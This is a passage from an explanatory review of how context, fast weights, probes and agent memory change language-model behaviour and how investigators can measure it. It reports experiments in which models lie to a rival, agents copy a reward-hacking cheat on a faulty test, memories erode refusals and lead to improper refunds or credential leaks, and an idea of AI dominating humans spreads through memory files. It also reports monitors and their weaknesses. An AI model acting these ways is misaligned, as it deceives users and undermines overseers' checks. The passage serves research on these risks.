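Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that many of these layers are equivalent to a more elaborate form of linear attention. In a simple case, one rule adds v kᵀ to the memory and another subtracts it. The direction doesn't matter because a model trained with the second rule can learn to produce −v instead of v, which results in the same memory.

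So f still carries information about the earlier text even under gradient ascent, but the training loss is a poor guide to what these layers remember. An investigator who measured how well f reproduces the values would conclude that the gradient-ascent model had a very poor memory, although it predicts text slightly better than the original. The result of replacing queries with keys is harder to reconcile with any kind of lookup.

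### Titans and the need to save momentum

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine a memory network of this kind with ordinary attention. Attention covers a limited stretch of recent text, and the memory network, M, carries information from further back. A third part consists of fixed vectors that hold general knowledge about the task. Only M's weights change while the model is in use:

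U ← ηU − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + U

The loss ℓ is the squared difference between M's output for a key and the correct value. Its gradient is large when a token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory more. U adds momentum, which lets a surprising token keep influencing updates for a while. The model computes η, θ and α from the input, and α controls how quickly M forgets.

A saved state must include the momentum U as well as M, because M alone, like the photograph of the pendulum, records position but not movement. Suppose M is a single number, the input is always k = 1 and v = 2, and η = 0.5, θ = 0.25 and α = 0.1. Starting from zero, M is 1 after the first token and 1.9 after the second, and U is 1 both times. The third token changes U to 0.55 and M to 2.26. An investigator who had saved only M after the second token would restart with U = 0 and get M = 1.76 after the third.

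The result can also depend on how many tokens the software processes at a time. To run faster, Titans computes all the gradients in a group of tokens from M as it was at the start of the group. In the delta-rule example above, processing two tokens one at a time gives S = 1 and then 1.5. If the software processes them together, each adds 1 to the starting value of 0, giving S = 2. This difference is much larger than a rounding error, so a record of the state has to include the group size.

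The published models are small by current standards, with 170 million to 760 million parameters, but Behrouz and colleagues report that they can handle contexts of more than 2 million tokens. Other researchers have had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

*ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because the model typically keeps no skill or knowledge after the software clears the memory.

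### Memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer's attention responds to every token, while its MLP weights never change after training. Unlike a brain, it has no parts that change at speeds in between. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

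Their alternative is a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals. Each block adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens and then changes its weights once. Suppose three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, the first has changed 625 times, the second 39 times and the third twice. The third block's weights last changed at token 8,192, so a measurement of them taken just after that update would still be accurate at token 10,000, while a measurement of the first block's weights would be out of date within 16 tokens.

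In HOPE, Behrouz and colleagues combine these blocks with a memory that also changes its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes this part as five linked memories, some of which control how fast the others learn and how much they retain. In the notation of the first section, part of G is now part of the state, so an investigator would need to know the current learning rate as well as the current contents to predict the next update. Letting the rule change freely can make the system unstable, and *VisionHOPE* had to limit the size of the updates to use the method on images.

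In one version of the design, a block returns to its starting weights when its context ends. If a developer let the slowest blocks keep their changes instead, the model's lasting weights would change with use.

### Which models use these layers

By 2026, several developers had released hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with layers that have a fixed-size state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of such models, cites Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) also cites Olmo Hybrid and Nemotron 3 Nano.

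These models don't all use the same rule. The two Nemotron models use Mamba layers, which let old information fade and add new information as linear attention does, but lack the delta rule's error correction. Titans and HOPE began as research designs. It is unclear whether any widely used model contains layers like theirs, partly because the developers of closed models seldom publish their architectures.

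A snapshot of a hybrid model must include the state of its linear layers as well as the key-value cache. *Who Asks, Who Answers* studied hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet and others that use Mamba-2. In both, it found that the attention layers retrieve information from earlier text, but the linear layers help build the query that determines what they retrieve. Restoring the cache but resetting the linear layers could therefore make the model retrieve the wrong information, even though the cache is intact.

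### Temporary state in models and in synapses

Fast weights are much like short-term plasticity. In both, recent input temporarily changes the strength of a connection without altering the lasting settings. The main practical difference is how easily an investigator can access the temporary changes.

| Temporary state | How it fades | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| A synapse's available vesicles (x) and release probability (u) | With time, usually within seconds | Estimate it from recent spike times and the synapse's time constants |
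| Key-value cache | Not at all until the software deletes it | Copy it, or recompute it from the text |
| Fast-weight matrix S | With each token, through forgetting or overwriting | Copy it, or recompute it from the text |
| Titans' memory network | With each token, through forgetting or overwriting | Copy both M and U, or recompute them from the text with the same group size |

A synapse recovers during silence, so its state depends on how much time has passed, whereas a model's state changes only when the model processes a token. If someone replies to a chatbot after a month and the software has kept the cache, every number in the cache is the same as when they left.

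Because the state is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, an investigator can also copy it for experiments. They can save it after 10,000 tokens, start a hundred continuations from that point, and reset the model to its empty state between tests. They can hold S fixed while the model continues to read. Clark and Abbott could do the same with changing connections only because their network was simulated. Investigators can also replace the state from one conversation with the state from another to find out whether a behaviour depends on what the model read earlier.

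A saved state is reliable only with the weights that produced it. The cached keys come from one version of W_K, and the queries compared with them come from the matching W_Q. If the developer changes those matrices, the new queries may no longer match the old keys correctly, and the investigator has to rebuild the state by running the text through the new model.

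## How context changes the meaning of internal measurements

Researchers usually train a probe once and then apply it to whatever activations the model produces. Its score for an answer a to a question q, asked after a context C, is:

φ = w·h(C, q, a) + b

Here h is the vector of activations, and w and b are numbers learned when researchers train the probe and fixed afterwards. The model's weights are fixed too, but h depends on the whole context, so the same answer to the same question can get a different score later in a conversation. The new score may mean that the model now treats the answer differently. It may also mean that w no longer picks out the property researchers trained the probe to detect.

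### A factuality probe on opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how stable such scores are in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions, with "yes" the correct answer to half of them. Some were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

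They attached both possible answers to each question in turn, as if the model had given them, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained the probe on general questions to score true answers above false ones, and summarised its performance as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here a_i⁺ is the true answer to question i and a_i⁻ is the false one. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the vacuum question, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, it subtracts 2. Because the margin is a sum, it can turn negative even if some questions still contribute positive amounts.

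In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of wrong answers followed. By the end of this short exchange, the margin on general questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the true one. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, T and R. T is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and R is 1 for the required answer and −1 for the other. A probe that computes T + 2R normally gives true answers 3 and false answers −3. On opposite day the false answer is the required one, so the true answer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the false answer scores −1 + 2 = 1. The true answer's score minus the false answer's falls from 6 to −2, although T still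 distinguishes true answers from false ones.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this confusion deliberately with a simple game. A model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then tested two probes on the conversations with rivals. Each probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random case where the secret is 1 above a random case where it is 0, so guessing would give 0.5.

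A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, meaning its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have just read a copy of the number from the prompt. Even so, its score shows that a result far below chance doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

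Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, with labels that still matched the truth, so that a probe relying on the required answer would do badly. They used the resulting probe, which was more robust, for their main experiments.

### When answers changed sides

They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. The other was written by a language model and has an AI character who describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

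Gemma's own answers changed in a similar pattern. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

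On the consciousness questions, denying subjective experience counts as correct, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is better evidence because its questions have clearer answers.

When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, the margin shifted in much the same way as in the replay, where Gemma had not written the replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting they were conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

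A single correction also had a large effect. The researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its earlier answers and the model criticises them. The margin on chakra questions moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. The margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank too, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

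Openly fictional stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious changed it somewhat more.

The smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker shifts, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change, perhaps because that model makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, also reversed on opposite day. The researchers couldn't use it for the consciousness test because it answered only 52.2 percent of those questions correctly even without a conversation.

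Steering was also unreliable. The researchers found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "no" on chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, adding it had similar effects with and without the conversation. A steering vector that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

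A direction that identifies a property very accurately can also be useless for changing behaviour. When Jayabahu added the direction that perfectly identified the secret number, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to the rival became truthful.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few concepts and tested few conversations, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. They measured factuality after the answer was in place, so their results don't show whether this representation influences the model's answer. The steering test used a different position in the text and doesn't resolve this question. Asking a question may also shift the model's representations, and the researchers don't know what mechanism produces the changes.

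### Words, opinions and personas

Context can change what a model represents even when nobody disputes a fact. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, wrote down the words in order and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. To find out whether the model had picked up the grid, they averaged each word's recent activations and measured how far apart neighbouring words were:

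E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of neighbours

This quantity is called the Dirichlet energy (E). If three words in a row have activations of 0, 3 and 1, E is 9 + 4 = 13. If the activations change to 0, 1 and 2, E falls to 2. In Llama, E fell as the list grew longer, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations came to look like the grid. Shortly after E reached its minimum, the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

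The old meanings do not always disappear. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a new circular order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday circle remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new circle appeared in the next two. An investigator who looked only at the first two directions would have missed the change. A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), found that models often can't apply such structures flexibly, so finding one doesn't prove that the model can use it.

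Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models' answers and actions rather than their activations. They asked each model for its views before and after a long task. In one task, two models debated safety questions and moral dilemmas for up to ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering 51 political questions. The researchers also measured behaviour, using tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a view. The table gives the share of cases in which each model changed sides.

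| Model | View after debate | Action after debate | View after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Chance probably has little effect on GPT-5's stated political views, which changed only 1.7 percent of the time after it researched the topics online. That figure doesn't show how much chance affected the debates, which used different questions.

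The reading effect did not depend on a few persuasive sentences. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view on 90 percent of a smaller set of questions. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, the figure was still 90 percent. They attribute the shift to the framing of the text as a whole, though they measured relatedness only by similarity in meaning.

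In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models moved from their usual assistant persona during conversations. They had three open models play up to 275 characters, and subtracted the average activations for those characters from the average for the models' ordinary behaviour. The resulting direction indicates how closely a model is keeping to the assistant persona. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model acting as the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI.

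The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. This suggests that a model's persona depends more on what the user has just written than on where the persona was a moment earlier, whereas the word "drift" implies a gradual build-up. However, the latest message also reflects the conversation so far.

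The position on the axis is related to behaviour. When the first turn asked the model to play a character and the second contained a harmful request, models that had moved further from the assistant persona complied more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by setting a minimum position:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, and τ is the minimum position along it. If τ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds 3v to the activations. If the position is already 7, it adds nothing. Enforcing this minimum reduced harmful answers to one set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability. However, the users were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable at the time.

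### Tools that ignore the order of the text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to activations that depend so heavily on context. An autoencoder's training loss adds up a separate error and penalty for each token, so shuffling the tokens' activations would not change it. This amounts to assuming that the concepts active at one token are independent of those active earlier, and that their number stays roughly constant. But Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activations in the models they studied, and that the activations became more complex as the text went on.

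An autoencoder can still detect some effects of context, because each activation already contains information from earlier tokens. But it may obscure a gradual change by describing two very similar activations with different sets of concepts.

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. Using Gemma 2 2B on a version of Park's task, they found that the predictable part clearly showed the layout of the words, while ordinary autoencoders showed it only partly. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next prediction as expected for 4 of 9 words. With the other methods, the prediction never changed as expected. The new method worked best in the middle layers. Its developers present it as an early example that others should improve on.

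### A role, a belief or a misleading probe

Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma's representations changed to fit the role it was playing. This would explain why the margin swung back and forth during the argument, and why a clearly fictional story had so little effect.

But role-playing doesn't always reverse a truth probe's results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a detailed prompt, the model stayed in character in every identity test. The researchers compared its activations for false claims the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light, with those for false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The claims the character would have believed scored slightly higher on the probe, but their scores stayed close to those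 of the other false claims and did not rise to the level of true ones. Giving the model up to 32 answers in the character's voice had a similarly small effect. Lampinen and colleagues used a different model, a different probe and conversations in which the AI character repeatedly asserted the claims, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

Alternatively, the conversation may have changed something like a belief. A person who believes a claim will usually defend it and draw conclusions from it. Sturgeon and colleagues tested for both by replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and asking further questions whose answers depended on the claim. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama defended the false claims only 14 percent of the time, and even less often with just a prompt. After more intensive character training, it defended them 62 percent of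 the time. Nobody has reported these tests for Gemma after the chakras conversation.

Role and belief may also overlap. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the context as evidence from which a model updates its belief about which of several concepts applies. A model could then assign a higher probability to being in a conversation with a mystic without changing the probability it assigns to chakras existing.

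The third possibility is that the probe never measured factuality, even after the researchers added the opposite-day examples. A probe that detected what the conversation treats as true would have been correct on every training example, because on opposite day the user asks for wrong answers but never disputes which answers are right. Its output would have reversed during the chakras conversation, where the AI character presents false claims as facts.

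To test this, researchers could train a new probe on both general and topical questions at the end of several such conversations, then test it on new questions. If one direction separated true from false answers on both kinds of question, the model would still represent the truth in a form that the old probe missed. In a similar case, Jayabahu found that a probe trained on prompts that stated the secret number scored only 0.282 when the model had to infer the number from a comparison, but a probe trained on the comparison prompts scored 1.000.

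Retraining a probe can itself give misleading results. Jayabahu also gave 14 variants of a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. Probes retrained for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Researchers should therefore report results from both the fixed and retrained probes.

To tell a role from a belief, an investigator could change the speaker or the task and see what carries over. After the chakras conversation, for example, the user could ask for help writing a medical leaflet. A belief should affect the advice, while a role should end when the task no longer calls for it. Finding the truth with a new probe would not distinguish the two, because a person who rejects a fact may still know that others accept it. The quick swings in the argument favour a role, but it is unclear why the margin did not fully recover after the correction.

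### What researchers can do with a recorded context

All these shifts come from unchanged weights responding to text that researchers can save, so researchers can replay them. This is impossible with the drift in a mouse's place cells. Researchers can also remove one message at a time to find which one caused a probe's output to reverse, then use the results to train a better probe.

Researchers have done parts of this. Lampinen and colleagues ran the same scripts through three sizes of Gemma. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with identical user messages while holding the model near its assistant persona. Qwen 3 32B had encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness in one of the original conversations, but responded more cautiously in the replay.

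Others have begun to map how representations change. In *Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations after each sentence of a story and traced how its representation of the story's emotions moved. The researchers asked the model to rate those emotions in separate runs so that the questions could not affect the recorded activations. Goodfire notes that much more work is needed on how models update their beliefs. *Belief Dynamics* predicts changes in behaviour. In the same family of models, the effect of adding examples to a prompt followed an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve. A mathematical model fitted to these results predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting.

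Probes can also be specific to one context. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences generated by 40 random processes with hidden states. For each sequence, the researchers trained a new probe on 1,000 tokens to recover the probabilities of the hidden states, then tested it on the other 4,000. The probes did better than controls, but each one needed correct labels from the sequence it was used on, and those labels would not be available when monitoring a real conversation.

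A general monitor would have to work on conversations it had not been trained on. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) makes some progress toward this by comparing probes that read one token with probes that read the whole conversation so far, and testing them on separate conversations. None of the studies described here has trained a factuality probe on many long conversations that mislead ordinary probes and then shown that it works on new topics. That would require conversations on many subjects, each with its own carefully checked questions.

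Outsiders can't measure the internal representations of closed models. Geng and colleagues could record GPT-5's answers and actions, but only OpenAI could check whether the model's representations had shifted along with its stated views.

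## Notes and memory stores that carry learning between sessions

A frozen model normally starts each session with an empty context, so it loses whatever it learned in the last one. To keep some of that learning, developers use a scaffold, which is software that calls the model, stores notes for it and gives it tools. A model that works through a scaffold over many steps is usually called an agent. An agent's behaviour can change from month to month even though its weights stay the same.

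### How a note reaches a later session

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday.

- Write: at the end of Monday's session, the model condenses the conversation into a note, "User is allergic to peanuts."
- Store: the scaffold saves the note in a file or database.
- Retrieve: on Thursday, the scaffold searches its notes for any that relate to the request, and finds this one.
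- Use: the scaffold puts the note into the context with the request, and the model reads it like any other text and picks a recipe without peanuts.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, give a rule for how memory changes:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is what happened in that session, and θ is the memory system's settings, including which model writes the notes. U is a learning rule, like G in the first section, but it changes M rather than the weights. Strictly speaking, M is part of the agent's state, although it can persist as long as a lasting change to a synapse.

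Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions, and none was best at everything. With GPT-4o mini, a store that kept the raw text lost no facts, but the agent gave an outdated value for 57 percent of the facts that had changed. With a memory that kept rewriting itself to stay short, the agent gave outdated values 19 percent of the time, but 88 percent of the facts were gone from the memory by the end.

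Zhu and colleagues also identified which stage caused errors by replacing parts of the process. Suppose an agent answers 40 percent of questions correctly on its own, 60 percent when given the relevant stored notes, and 90 percent when given the original conversations. Then retrieval accounts for 20 points of error, writing for 30, and the model's use of the information for 10. They treat such figures as a guide to where to look for problems, because the stages can affect each other.

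### Files, records, vectors and tools

The simplest memory is a text file that the scaffold loads at the start of a session. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from CLAUDE.md. In OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, the model reads and edits its memory files directly (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, *Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026). Skill files describe how to do a particular job, and the scaffold loads them when that job comes up. These skills can go out of date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls it "skill shadowing" when conditions change but an agent keeps using a stored procedure that used to work.

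Larger memories need a search step. The software turns each record of past work and the new request into vectors, then retrieves the records whose vectors are most similar to the request's. Some systems store whole records of successes and failures, and others store only the lessons a model drew from them.

A memory can also consist of key and value vectors, the same kind of numbers that fill a transformer's key-value cache. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, freeze a model and train a small set of these vectors, Z, to stand in for a long document. The model first writes practice conversations about parts of the document. Training then adjusts Z to minimise:

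loss = Σ KL( p(next token | document) ‖ p(next token | Z) )

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is zero when the model predicts every token of the practice conversations the same way with Z as with the relevant part of the document. On long-document tests, the model answered as well with these "Cartridges" as with the full text in context, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. So far, researchers have mostly used them for documents, but Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest they could give chatbots a long-term memory.

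Finally, an agent can change its own tools or scaffold. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which they could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second. For example, a tool for unpacking archive files might work on an ordinary archive but let a malicious one overwrite system files. Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time, averaged over eight models.

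In another test, software searched for the workflow that made an agent best at coding. The resulting workflow generated three answers and chose one. After this change, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3 percent to 5.6 percent. The new workflow doesn't look dangerous, but its selection step favoured detailed answers, which can do more harm when the request is harmful.

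### What a snapshot of an agent must hold

Suppose an online shop allows refunds for 30 days and runs two copies of one model. Copy A has a saved note about a customer who got a refund after 60 days and left a five-star rating. Copy B has a note about a customer who left five stars after a polite explanation of the 30-day limit. When a customer asks for a refund on day 45, copy A gives the refund and copy B explains the policy. If someone swaps the notes, copy A explains the policy and copy B gives the refund.

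The search settings can also change what the model does, even when the weights and notes stay the same. Suppose copy A also has a note of the refund policy, but that note is slightly less similar to the customer's message than the note about the five-star refund. If the scaffold retrieves only the best match, the model doesn't receive the policy. If it retrieves two, the model receives both notes and may refuse the refund.

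A complete snapshot of an agent therefore includes:

- the model's weights and its standing instructions
- everything in memory, including the dates of notes if the search favours recent ones
- the retrieval code, its settings and the model that turns text into vectors for searching
- the model and instructions that write or condense the notes
- the scaffold and tools, with their exact versions, and any outside data they read
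- the files of any stored key and value vectors

To replay a session already under way, an investigator also needs its context and the other items listed earlier for an exact rerun. A Cartridge's contents also depend on how it was trained, so unlike an ordinary cache, it can't be rebuilt just by running the document through the model.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the notes after 30 sessions and left the model that answers questions unchanged. In a memory that rewrote itself and had started with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the note writer, the replacement caused an extra loss of 64 percent of the stored facts by session 50, while stores that kept the raw text lost nothing.

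Because text notes aren't tied to one set of weights, an investigator can also hold the memory fixed and change the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this by giving other models read-only access to frozen memory stores. It compares each model's results with and without the memory, which separates the effect of the notes from differences between the models.

### When ordinary memories make an agent less safe

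Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests when it had no saved strategies and 54.4 percent when it had them. When they told it to treat the strategies as references rather than rules, refusals rose to 66.9 percent. The main comparison was between having the strategies and having no memory, so it doesn't show whether particular strategies caused the drop in refusals or whether any long text about completing coding tasks would have had a similar effect.

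Such changes can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A snapshot from round 50 would have been accurate but would not have shown that this change was coming.

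Showing that memory causes a gradual decline is harder, because an agent's work also changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company heading towards collapse. Violations such as leaking private information built up, but they also built up with an agent that had no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

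The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at regular intervals and tested every copy with the same 40 requests. The tests couldn't add anything to the memory. The researchers also ran each request without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

In simulated office work for a medical practice and a university, violations generally became more common as memory grew. Systems that kept information for a long time and searched it broadly reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 percent of requests, while a system that used only recent messages mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent. These rates are far higher than a user should expect, because the researchers chose requests on which at least one system had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower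 rates. Shuffling the past interactions preserved most of the increase, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that keep their memories in text files. Each of 20 tasks involved a saved workflow that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers left the workflow unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes around it. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 2 of the 20 tasks (10 percent) on one platform and 6 (30 percent) on another, but with so few tasks the gap may be due to chance.

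### Influence through a shared record

Agents can also change each other's behaviour without any long-term memory. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Only 7 percent of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

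The weights were fixed throughout, but adding one line to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

This experiment shows influence through shared context, not long-term memory. Vaid separately tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory would cause lasting misbehaviour.

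Ideas designed to spread can survive in memory files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent told to promote an idea in a team of six working on a coding project. At the end, they warned the agents that their contexts would be wiped and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents recorded a commitment to protecting whales. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In a second experiment, agents met briefly and had their contexts wiped between meetings, but ideas still passed from one to the next through saved files.

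The researchers had refined these messages over many rounds to make them spread, so the results don't show how often messages would spread by accident. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

### What an investigator can learn by reading a memory

An investigator can read a text note, correct one word of it, or delete it and run the agent again, which nobody can do with a memory held in synapses.

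Stored vectors are easy to copy and delete, but nobody can read them like a note. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "latent memory" for information held in caches, activations and similar vectors instead of readable text. In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) found that training a Cartridge changed its values much more than its keys. Diaz then replaced the keys of a Cartridge trained on medical records with keys trained on a different text. Correct answers to 200 medical questions fell from 76 to 68 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 71 to 57 for Qwen3 4B. Most of what the Cartridge had learned about the records must therefore be in its values, but an investigator still can't tell from this what any particular value means.

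Questioning a model with a Cartridge loaded can reveal some of the Cartridge's contents, but the Cartridge can also have effects that don't show up in answers about the stored document. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, asked models general questions unrelated to the document. The models answered less accurately with a Cartridge loaded, followed instructions less well and sometimes attributed their answers to the document. These problems were worse than with the full document in the context. A simple filter that removed the Cartridge for unrelated questions brought the models close to their normal performance.

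Reading a note doesn't always reveal how an agent will use it, either. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent that read two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offering a colleague £25,000. It saved a summary that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Someone checking the summary against the emails might find nothing wrong, because the harm came from applying it to the third employee.

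Deliberate concealment makes this harder. *Thought Virus* examines how apparently unrelated words in a prompt can bias a model towards a concept, and how that bias can spread to other agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack that splits forbidden content across several memories, which the agent later combines.

Reading a note together with the request that retrieved it reveals more than reading the note alone. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads both before the agent answers. It caught 97 percent of memory-related violations in the medical simulation and 98.4 percent in the university one. The monitor's combined scores for accuracy and coverage imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so it would be better used to trigger further checks than to block answers.

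### Removing notes to find a cause

Suppose an agent with 20 notes has started giving improper refunds. An investigator can run it once with all the notes, then once with each note removed in turn, which takes 21 runs. Testing every combination of notes would take 2²⁰ runs, or 1,048,576. If the agent's answers vary by chance and each test needs 50 runs, the first method takes 1,050 runs and the second about 52 million.

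Removing one note at a time works well if a single note is responsible, but it can mislead if several notes act together, as when two notes both affect refunds.

| Notes present | If either note is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Refund | Refund |
| A only | Refund | No refund |
| B only | Refund | No refund |
| Neither | No refund | No refund |

If either note is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Vaid's results suggest this is a practical problem. GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9 percent of the time when the record contained no accepted cheats, 86 percent when it contained one and 94 percent when it contained three. Removing one of the three would probably have made little difference, although removing all three would have prevented most of the cheating.

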